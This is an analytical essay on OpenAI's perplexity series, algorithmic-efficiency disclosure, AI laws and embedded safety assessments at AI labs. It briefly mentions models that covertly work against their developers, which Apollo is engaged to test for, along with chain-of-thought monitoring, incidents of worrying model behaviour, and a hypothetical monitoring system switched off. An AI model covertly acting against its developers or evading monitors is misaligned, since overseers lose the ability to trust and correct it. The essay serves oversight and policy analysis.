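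The post also plots the series, which fell unevenly. In a long commentary on the post, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. The steep improvement began with GPT-5.3. Perplexity fell sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and again from GPT-6.2 to an internal model.

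In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the 2026 fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It adds that AI systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from more compute.

### The missing compute

The post gives no training compute for any model. Outside estimates suggest that training compute did not rise with every release. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. It attributes this to OpenAI's shortage of chips and to researchers having found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If they were right, part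 of the 2026 drop in perplexity came from bigger training runs.

The flat stretch would be the most useful part of the series if OpenAI published the compute behind it. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, so their compute could be compared directly. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5.2 took 5 × 10²⁴ (both invented figures), pretraining became four times as efficient in about three years, or 1.6 times a year, even though the plot is nearly flat. If both models took the same compute, there was no gain by this measure.

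thezvi concludes from the flat stretch that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. That may be right about capability, but it doesn't follow that pretraining methods stood still. OpenAI could have used better methods to make models cheaper to train or run instead of making them better at prediction. It could also have built several releases on one base model, in which case some of the points on the plot would be repeats.

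To compare models with different losses, outsiders would need two more sets of figures:

- the pretraining FLOP for each base model
- a curve of loss against compute for a family of models that OpenAI trained with one fixed method and tested on the same code.

Outsiders could calculate the compute-equivalent gain from these. Knowing how the training data changed would also help, because adding more code to the data can lower the loss on a code test even if the algorithm is no better.

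A developer can disclose a model's pretraining compute with two numbers, its active parameters (N, those it uses for each token) and its pretraining tokens (D). Lockwood lists 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion pretraining tokens for MAI-Base-1, an earlier Microsoft model. The $6ND$ rule gives 6 × (3.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The unknown floor

Even with the compute figures, the conversion depends on the irreducible loss $E$, the part of the code that no model could predict. Suppose that with unchanged methods, the loss above this floor falls as compute to the power −0.1:

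$$L = E + kC^{-0.1} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)^{10}$$

The table applies this to a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.80, using an invented exponent and invented floors. The last column assumes the developer actually used 10 times as much compute for the second model, so whatever remains is the efficiency gain.

| Floor | Loss above the floor | Equivalent increase in compute | Efficiency gain if compute rose 10-fold |
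|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 0.80 | 3.2-fold | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 to 0.50 | 6-fold | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.30 | 18-fold | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 to 0.20 | 58-fold | 5.8 |

With a floor of 0.3, the newer methods would be worse than the old ones, since 10 times the compute achieved only what 6 times should have. With a floor of 0.6, they would be almost six times as efficient. The same curve applied to OpenAI's own figures, from GPT-4's 0.91 to the mathematics model's 0.76, gives an equivalent increase in compute of 17 times with the lower floor and about 750 times with the higher one. Halving the exponent from 0.1 to 0.05 would square every equivalent increase, so 6 would become 38 and 58 would become about 3,300.

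Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know the floor, which is the inherent entropy of the data, and lists this among the metric's weaknesses. He expects models to reach 0.68, so if his extrapolation is right the floor must be lower than that, but it could still be 0.3 or 0.6. Researchers normally estimate the floor by extrapolating a fitted curve, and Ho's team could not estimate it precisely from published results. A developer with its own family of carefully matched models should do better, but its estimate would still be an extrapolation.

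OpenAI expects progress in perplexity to look slower as models approach the floor, while smaller improvements correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The invented curve illustrates the slowdown. If the floor is 0.3, going from 0.90 to 0.80 takes 6 times the compute, and going from 0.80 to 0.70 takes 9 times. If the floor is 0.6, the same steps take 58 times and about 1,000 times. The claim about intelligence is a conjecture that loss curves cannot confirm.

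### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Loss is an average per token, and developers use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. According to Mint's *Explained*, perplexity can help compare models tested on the same dataset with the same tokenization.

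Measuring the loss per byte removes this problem, because the number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If a token covers $B$ bytes on average, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{B \ln 2}$$

where dividing by $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 with 4 bytes per token and another has a loss of 0.90 with 5 bytes per token. The first needs 0.80 / (4 × 0.693) = 0.29 bits per byte and the second 0.90 / (5 × 0.693) = 0.26. The model with the higher loss is therefore the better predictor. Prediction and compression are equivalent here, which is why Pachocki calls pretraining the training of a compressor. In principle, the first model could compress a million bytes of code to about 36,000 and the second to about 32,000.

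OpenAI's own figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a concern thezvi mentions. If the newer tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4's 0.91 would equal about 0.96 in the newer units. A later model that also scored 0.91 would then be a real improvement, so the flat stretch would hide some progress. The tokenizer change can't by itself explain the later fall, which began with GPT-5.3.

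### Microsoft's result on the same test

Microsoft soon added a second company's figure. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, in a statement that thezvi reproduces. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the set, and its model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so Suleyman considers the numbers directly comparable. He puts the result in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For comparisons with companies that use other tokenizers, he suggests bits per byte, along with different test sets, since Microsoft's access to OpenAI's is a special case. (Microsoft is an OpenAI shareholder and has a licence to its technology until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026).)

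Microsoft has also disclosed more than OpenAI about the resources behind its model. Exame reports that pretraining used 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, and that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. For GPT-4, Transformer cites leaked data that point to about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. If each GB200 did eight times as much useful work as an A100, which is roughly the ratio of their peak speeds at 16-bit precision, Microsoft's run used about twice as much compute as GPT-4's.

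That ratio allows a rough estimate of efficiency. On the invented curve above, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.819 takes 5 times the compute if the floor is 0.3 and 32 times if it is 0.6. Dividing by two to account for the extra compute gives an efficiency gain of about 2.5 or 16. Neither number can be trusted as a measurement, because the GPT-4 data come from a leak, the curve is invented, and the two models may not share a tokenizer. But the calculation shows that once the compute is roughly known, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the curve.

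If OpenAI published the training compute for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, outsiders could compare it with the compute Microsoft used to reach nearly the same loss, and would hardly need the curve. The comparison would show which company's pretraining was more efficient on this code, but it wouldn't measure progress over time.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, Microsoft says that pretraining the same model was 4 to 12 times as efficient, in FLOP, as pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese model. OpenAI's series includes no such ratio, though Microsoft's figure is a claim about its own product.

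### How reliable is the series?

OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small, according to thezvi. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 (an invented but plausible value), the random error in the average over $n$ tokens is $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.02 for 10,000 tokens and 0.002 for a million. The true error would be larger because tokens in the same file are related. But every model is tested on the same files, so an unusually hard file raises all their scores, and its effect partly cancels out in comparisons. Chance could easily hide the difference between two neighbouring models, but it is unlikely to have produced a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 unless the dataset is tiny.

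More seriously, a small set from one company's codebase may not represent code in general, let alone other text. OpenAI's programmers presumably reuse the same libraries and conventions throughout. If newer models trained on more code of that kind, their predictions would improve more on the test files than elsewhere.

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the plot is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible. A gradual effect, such as training data covering newer programming libraries, would not explain the shape well, because it should also have lowered the loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A sudden change in the training data around GPT-5.3 would fit better. For example, OpenAI might have started to train on other parts of its codebase that closely resemble the held-out files. There is no evidence that it did, but the published figures can't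 rule it out. Results for the same models on several unrelated texts would settle most of the question, since a real improvement in pretraining should appear in all of them.

The perplexity series certainly omits the gains from post-training, and those gains are large. Pachocki himself says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. The series shows almost none of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Ho's team equated with a roughly 500-fold increase in compute. Anyone who used the series to measure software progress would therefore find very little in a period when benchmark scores rose quickly.

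Loss and capability are also less closely linked than the table of abilities suggests. OpenAI matched abilities to loss levels after the fact, and Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The mathematics results came when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, but thezvi objects that this doesn't show the lower loss caused them, since nearly everything about the models improves over time. A fair test would give base models with different losses the same post-training and compare their performance in mathematics. Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS also say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

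The series is still good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining changed in 2026. It is much better evidence about the quality of the base models than about how efficiently OpenAI produced them.

### A limit on loss

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He thinks AI could bring about a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He also wants shared rules for testing such models and challenging their safety cases to be in place by the time anyone first uses them.

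A limit on loss automatically accounts for efficiency gains from pretraining, whereas a limit on training compute gets weaker as methods improve. In a comment that thezvi quotes, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus argued similarly, in a personal capacity, that perplexity is a better basis for a limit than compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from compute efficiency.

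But a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through post-training, which the metric doesn't measure. It could also move back above a limit of 0.70 per token by changing its tokenizer. A model with a loss of 0.68 at 4 bytes per token would have a loss of 0.85 at 5 bytes per token if it predicted the text equally well. Measuring loss in bits per byte would prevent this, but the developer could still raise its loss by training on less text that resembles the test.

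Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify a threshold, a safety milestone, or who would check compliance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the post and said he hoped the industry could agree on common limits, but Abu-Fadel points out that his praise doesn't make the proposal company policy.

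Microsoft gave the most concrete reply by the end of November. Suleyman committed the company to sharing its pretraining progress on a common test set, but not to stopping at any level. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the disclosure and hoped that other companies would follow. thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, but suggested that securities law might prevent Anthropic, which had recently sold shares to the public, from doing so before its quiet period ended on 14 December.

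## Why disclose efficiency gains to outsiders, and why withhold them?

Leading developers usually treat internal pretraining figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI published some of its figures because it considered shared safety measures more urgent than hiding its position from competitors. Whether other developers should do the same, and also publish the compute figures that OpenAI left out, depends on what outsiders need to know and how much that information would help competitors.

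### Compute thresholds lose their reach

Some AI rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of compute. They give outsiders a reason to want efficiency figures:

1. Regulators choose a threshold because they expect models above it to have capabilities that need oversight.
2. Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for those capabilities, so later models can have them and still fall below the threshold.
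3. Regulators can correct the threshold only if they know how fast the required compute is falling, and outside estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year.
4. Developers know how much compute their own models used, so they can estimate the rate better.

Therefore, developers should give regulators their figures.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP will need a ninth as much two years later, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows what happens to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if regulators lower it each year at a guessed rate.

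| Rate regulators assume | Actual rate | Threshold after two years | Compute the capability needs by then | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3-fold a year | 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 times too high |
| 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 11 times too high |
| 10-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 times too low |

In the last row, the rule would cover many models that lack the capability, including some from small developers.

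The argument is weaker if regulators only want the threshold to pick out the biggest spenders, whatever their models can do. Even for a rule about capabilities, regulators would need figures from several developers, including some that are behind the leaders. A threshold becomes outdated at the pace of catch-up progress, but a leading developer's experiments measure only how fast its own methods improve.

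### A sign that AI is speeding up AI research

The second argument concerns what efficiency could reveal about AI's role in its own development:

1. Developers use their newest models for research, often before they release them.
2. If the models help a lot, better algorithms and data arrive sooner, so the compute needed for a given result falls faster.
3. Developers can measure that fall in their own training runs before outsiders see any product.

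A regular efficiency figure could therefore give outsiders an early warning.

Such a warning could prevent the surprise that Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe in *When AI Builds AI*. They warn that AI research could accelerate enormously inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside and suddenly have a very large impact. Their report follows a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

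Outside estimates are too uncertain to give much warning that progress is speeding up. If progress doubles in speed, the halving time halves and the yearly factor is squared, so a 3-fold yearly gain becomes 9-fold. Both values fall within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50. An analyst who used the same method every year could notice a change in the trend without knowing the exact rate, but only after enough new models had come out.

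Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect AI-driven acceleration to appear as large, sustained increases in compute efficiency. They caution that an efficiency figure doesn't show what caused the gain. The cause could be better algorithms, better data or larger training runs, since some methods save more compute at larger scale. A developer that bought many more chips could therefore report faster efficiency progress even if AI contributed nothing.

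Efficiency is also unlikely to be the earliest sign. It is a result of research, so changes in how researchers spend their time, or in how much compute goes to internal AI agents, should appear sooner. But those changes reveal less about the consequences. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could automate most research tasks while one remaining human task limited overall progress. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the measures of automation, whereas an efficiency figure would capture the acceleration.

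Disclosing efficiency gains might not settle the argument about where AI is heading. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary evidence. When AI automates more research tasks, for example, those who expect rapid progress see compounding growth, while those who expect a plateau see the easy tasks running out. Efficiency data can show whether progress has accelerated, but not how long the acceleration will last.

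### Agreements to limit the pace

Several AI companies have called for limits on how fast the most capable models improve. Anyone who wants to check compliance faces this problem:

1. A model's capability depends on both physical compute and efficiency.
2. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data center's power use, but neither shows how efficient the company's methods are.
3. A company could therefore keep to a limit on hardware while its models improved quickly.

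So a workable agreement needs information about efficiency as well as hardware.

Suppose developers agree to hold their largest training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for two years, while their methods become 4 times as efficient each year. By the end, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve what would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start, yet inspectors would find no violation.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some recent evidence for this concern. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising almost twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that this didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Someone who tracked only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have missed the change.

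Hardware limits would still slow progress to some extent. If many efficiency gains depend on scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, a cap on training compute would slow those gains too. Inspectors can also check hardware while relying less on what the company tells them. But better data and post-training could continue to improve models under a cap, so efficiency figures would still be needed.

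### Models the public can't see

Nearly all outside estimates of efficiency gains rely on released models. If developers have better unreleased models, those estimates are out of date, and only the developers can correct them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

A steady delay makes outsiders overestimate the compute needed today, and a growing delay also makes them underestimate the rate of progress. Suppose outsiders see a company's models six months late, and the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year. Their estimate of the compute needed today will be about 3 times too high, but their estimate of the yearly rate will be right if the delay stays at six months. If the delay grows to nine months over a year, they will see only nine months of progress in that year and measure a 5.6-fold fall.

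Toner and colleagues expect that companies may hold back their best models for longer if those models give them an advantage in research. So the error could grow just when AI starts to accelerate its own development.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thezvi says that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the internal models makes that reading untenable, but it raises the estimated acceleration only from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. That change is small compared with the uncertainty, since The Indian Express gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

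### What the proposals ask developers to measure

Chan and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose 14 metrics to track how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. Toner and colleagues list indicators that the workshop's participants considered valuable or easy to collect. Four of these measures directly concern efficiency.

| Measure | Proposed by | What it would show | Their assessment |
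|---|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency improvements | Chan and colleagues | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given evaluation score, in training and inference | Fairly feasible, low to moderate sensitivity |
| Distribution of compute use | Chan and colleagues | FLOP spent on pretraining, post-training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Fairly feasible, high sensitivity |
| Effective compute, or compute multipliers | Toner and colleagues | Change in the compute needed for a fixed training loss | Especially valuable and easy to collect |
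| Gap between internal and public models | Toner and colleagues | How far the models in use inside a company are ahead of its released ones | Easy to collect |

The two efficiency measures would produce different results because training loss does not capture gains from post-training. Regulators who collected both without noting the difference would be comparing figures that don't measure the same thing.

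Accurate figures could also be expensive to produce. Chan and colleagues note that a company might have to train extra models it would never use, though comparing post-training methods would cost less, and rough estimates from existing training runs could still help. Their list of priorities, which covers metrics they consider relatively neglected, includes the distribution of compute but not compute efficiency.

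In June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which addresses disclosure more broadly. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it describes specific technical questions a developer could answer and areas where companies could be more open about risk.

### Trade secrets

A company's efficiency affects what it pays for each new model and how cheaply it can serve customers. If one developer reported that its methods had improved 10-fold in a year and another reported 3-fold, investors and rivals would learn a lot about which company was ahead. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to advertise their efficiency gains and lagging ones to hide them. They consider compute use more sensitive than efficiency gains because it reveals both a company's resources and how productive its research is. Many leading developers stopped disclosing pretraining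 compute in 2024.

Nathan Calvin, a commentator quoted by thezvi, replies that perplexity can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish it. This doesn't follow, because OpenAI acknowledged a downside to publishing and accepted it, and the downside could be greater for another company.

Some uses of efficiency data don't require figures for individual companies. Chan and colleagues suggest an industry-wide aggregate, which would be less sensitive and still enough to adjust a compute threshold. Enough companies have to take part, though, because if only two do, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. An aggregate also can't show whether a particular company is keeping to an agreement.

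### Helping rivals go faster

A more serious objection is that disclosure could increase the danger it is meant to help manage. Suppose a leading developer is 4 times as efficient as its rivals and publishes its methods. Each rival's effective compute quadruples, as if it had bought four times as many chips. If efficiency triples each year, the rivals would have needed about 15 months to make the same gain themselves. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish cites the risk of giving others a "roadmap" as one reason for keeping the causes of the company's speed-up confidential.

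This is a strong reason not to publish methods. But knowing that a company became 4 times as efficient last year doesn't tell a rival how to do the same. Regulators can adjust a threshold, and inspectors can check a limit on the pace, without knowing which algorithm produced the gain.

Disclosing only the size of an efficiency gain carries some risk, because rivals learn that a large gain is possible and worth looking for. Disclosing a breakdown of its causes is riskier. If a company said that most of its gain came from a particular kind of synthetic data, its rivals would know where to look. Yet outsiders need some kind of breakdown to judge whether AI caused an acceleration. The objection that disclosure helps rivals is therefore strongest when outsiders need to know what caused the gains, and much weaker when they only need to know how fast efficiency is improving.

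### Figures that mislead

An accurate efficiency figure can still mislead, because a 10-fold gain might refer to catch-up progress or to frontier progress. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on which scoring 50% takes less compute every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. The efficiency figure would show steady progress even though the best systems had stopped improving on that test.

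Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a similar problem with a related figure, Anthropic's speed-up from using AI in its research. In August 2026, the company said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

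The securities law concern that thezvi raises also applies here. Investors might ask why the documents for Anthropic's share sale left out a figure that the company later published, and they could challenge every choice behind that figure.

The best way to prevent misunderstanding is to publish the number with its definition, reference date, range of compute and uncertainty. Withholding it doesn't help, because the public is left with outside estimates that differ by a factor of 20. A company can publish before it has solved every problem of comparison. thezvi argues that comparisons between models in the same family matter most at first, and outsiders can follow these without a measure that works across companies.

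### Figures that companies can game

When money or regulation depends on a figure, companies have a reason to make it look higher or lower, depending on the audience. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investment. Chan and colleagues worry that companies may understate how much research AI has automated for fear of government intervention.

A developer can easily understate or overstate its efficiency gains, even with results from real experiments. Suppose its methods improved 10-fold in a year, with a factor of 2.5 from pretraining and 4 from post-training. It could report a 2.5-fold gain by measuring training loss, or the full 10-fold gain by measuring benchmark scores. It could also report a 20-fold gain by comparing its new model with an old one that used twice as much compute as the old methods required.

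Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because each has different weaknesses. They also recommend asking independent organizations to confirm the results or collect the data under a standard protocol. Agreeing on the measure in advance would also stop a company from choosing among 2.5, 10 and 20 after seeing the results. But the agreed measure would need regular updates. Toner and colleagues warn that disclosure rules written into law can become outdated and make it harder to change what companies share as understanding improves.

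### Revealing the pace without revealing the methods

A developer can disclose the size of its efficiency gain, the compute and performance figures behind it, the causes of the gain, or the methods. Outsiders can recalculate the gain from the compute and performance figures without knowing the methods, though they still have to trust those figures. The developer can use different forms of disclosure to give each kind of information to a different audience.

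| Form of disclosure | What it reveals | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public growth rate | How fast one company's methods improve | Whether the rate is consistent with released models |
| Public range | The same, less precisely | The same, but more results will fit |
| Delayed publication | Potentially compute, causes and methods, once they are less useful to rivals | Past claims, in as much detail as the company publishes |
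| Confidential report to a government | Compute, internal models and perhaps causes, to officials only | Officials can compare companies, but the public has to trust them |
| Full access for an auditor | Data and methods, to a few people | The auditor can examine the evidence, but the public mostly sees the conclusions |

A range can be nearly as useful as an exact rate. If a developer says that its methods become 3 to 5 times as efficient each year, the gain over two years is between 9 and 25 times, with the upper figure less than three times the lower. Outside estimates of 3 to 60 times a year imply a gain of between 9 and 3,600 times over the same period.

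Delaying publication protects methods well but makes a growth rate much less useful. If the halving time drops from eight months to four, efficiency rises 8-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. If the company publishes that figure a year late, efficiency may have risen another 8-fold before anyone outside learns of the change. A company could avoid this by publishing the rate promptly and the methods later.

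For confidential reporting, Toner and colleagues suggest giving the government detailed information and the public more general information. In the United States, companies could report through voluntary partnerships with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to require companies to share information. Workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally, but Toner and colleagues think strict legal requirements could make companies more cautious by giving their lawyers more control. Participants disagreed about how much disclosure should be mandatory.

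An auditor can examine the causes of a gain without revealing them to competitors. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, says that AI companies currently "do the homework and grade the homework". Some already give access to METR, an outside reviewer. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to specific nonpublic information, such as how the companies use those models internally.

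The public then has to rely on the auditor's judgement, so the terms of access matter. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR had to let the company remove nonpublic information, but kept the right to say whether any had been removed and whether important findings depended on it. An auditor can also correct a company without publishing all the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

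For most of the purposes above, it would be enough for a company to promptly publish a range for its efficiency gains and give an auditor access to the underlying data. The range would help regulators adjust thresholds. The auditor could check the range, take unreleased models into account, and investigate whether AI had caused an acceleration. Rivals would learn roughly how fast the company was improving, but not how.

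## What must developers reveal today, and to whom?

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require developers to state how much more efficient their methods have become. An outsider could still calculate the gain by comparing models' training compute and their scores on a common test. Only the EU law requires developers to record both, and they show the compute figure to regulators, not to the public.

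| Law | Applies from | Is a figure for training compute required? | Who receives the required information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 for new general-purpose models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | Yes | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, with less detail for businesses that build on the model |
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | No | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services |
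| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | No | The public and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

### What EU regulators could calculate

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the provider. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Most outside estimates leave out the last two, so the EU's figures should be more complete.

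Providers must also keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. It covers the number of parameters, the computing resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP) and the training time. For models with systemic risk, it also covers evaluation results. If two of a company's models got the same score on the same test, officials could calculate the efficiency gain even if the company didn't report it.

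Officials would rarely have two models with the same score to compare, and converting a difference in scores into compute requires a curve relating the two, which the documentation need not include. A single total for compute also doesn't show how much of the gain came from post-training. The documentation duty applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so officials could miss those it uses only internally.

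Businesses that build on a model receive its parameter count but not its training compute. The parameter count is enough to estimate the FLOP per token of a dense model, but not of a mixture-of-experts model.

The Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as algorithmic improvements, which gives the Commission a reason to estimate the rate of progress. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so it can demand some of the data it needs for that estimate.

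### State laws in the United States

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to state the model's compute in any of these documents. A reader learns only that it exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and two models above that threshold could differ in compute by a factor of 10.

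The largest developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Unlike the EU's documentation, these summaries cover unreleased models, but they don't have to include compute or efficiency. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but it doesn't require developers to supply figures showing how fast the definition's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is becoming outdated.

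New York modelled the final version of the RAISE Act closely on SB 53. The RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents sooner, within 72 hours, but adds no requirement to disclose a compute figure.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, but whether they could support an efficiency estimate depends on what the auditors examine. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety plan without knowing the training compute of a series of models, so even a thorough audit might not produce the figures needed to calculate a gain.

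### Voluntary commitments in September 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions and values, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. This monitoring could provide the capability data for an efficiency calculation, but the pledges NPR describes don't cover the compute data it also needs.

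Anthropic had promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. In mid-September it announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will have access similar to an employee's. Scripps News reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators a level of access to internal systems comparable to that of its own risk teams.

Anthropic also published figures on its pace that month. It said Claude led 26% of its research and development and had some part in 90% of it, with about 30,000 AI agents at work internally at any time. Between 6% and 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task, went to safety monitoring. The figures don't include Anthropic's total compute or any measure of how efficiently it trains models. OpenAI's transparency report from the same week covered six incidents of worrying model behavior and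 didn't measure automation.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Ten days later, the company set out the areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and the principles they should follow. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

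| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant data and evaluation results, monitoring records, approved staff |
| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run |
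| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of alignment tests that OpenAI runs after post-training | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Analyze models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Internal models and systems, in less clearly defined terms |

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December, so it can't finish before mid-January 2027. The two organizations intend to follow it with a broader assessment of about eight weeks. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but haven't settled its scope.

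OpenAI controls much of what the assessors see. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavorable. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can ask for more access during the pilot, but that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

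OpenAI can also ask both organizations to redact confidential information from their reports. For Apollo, this includes the evidence behind a conclusion, although an unfavorable finding isn't by itself a valid reason for a redaction. Both organizations can tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

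Under a separate rule in the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the records Apollo can see don't show this and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions.

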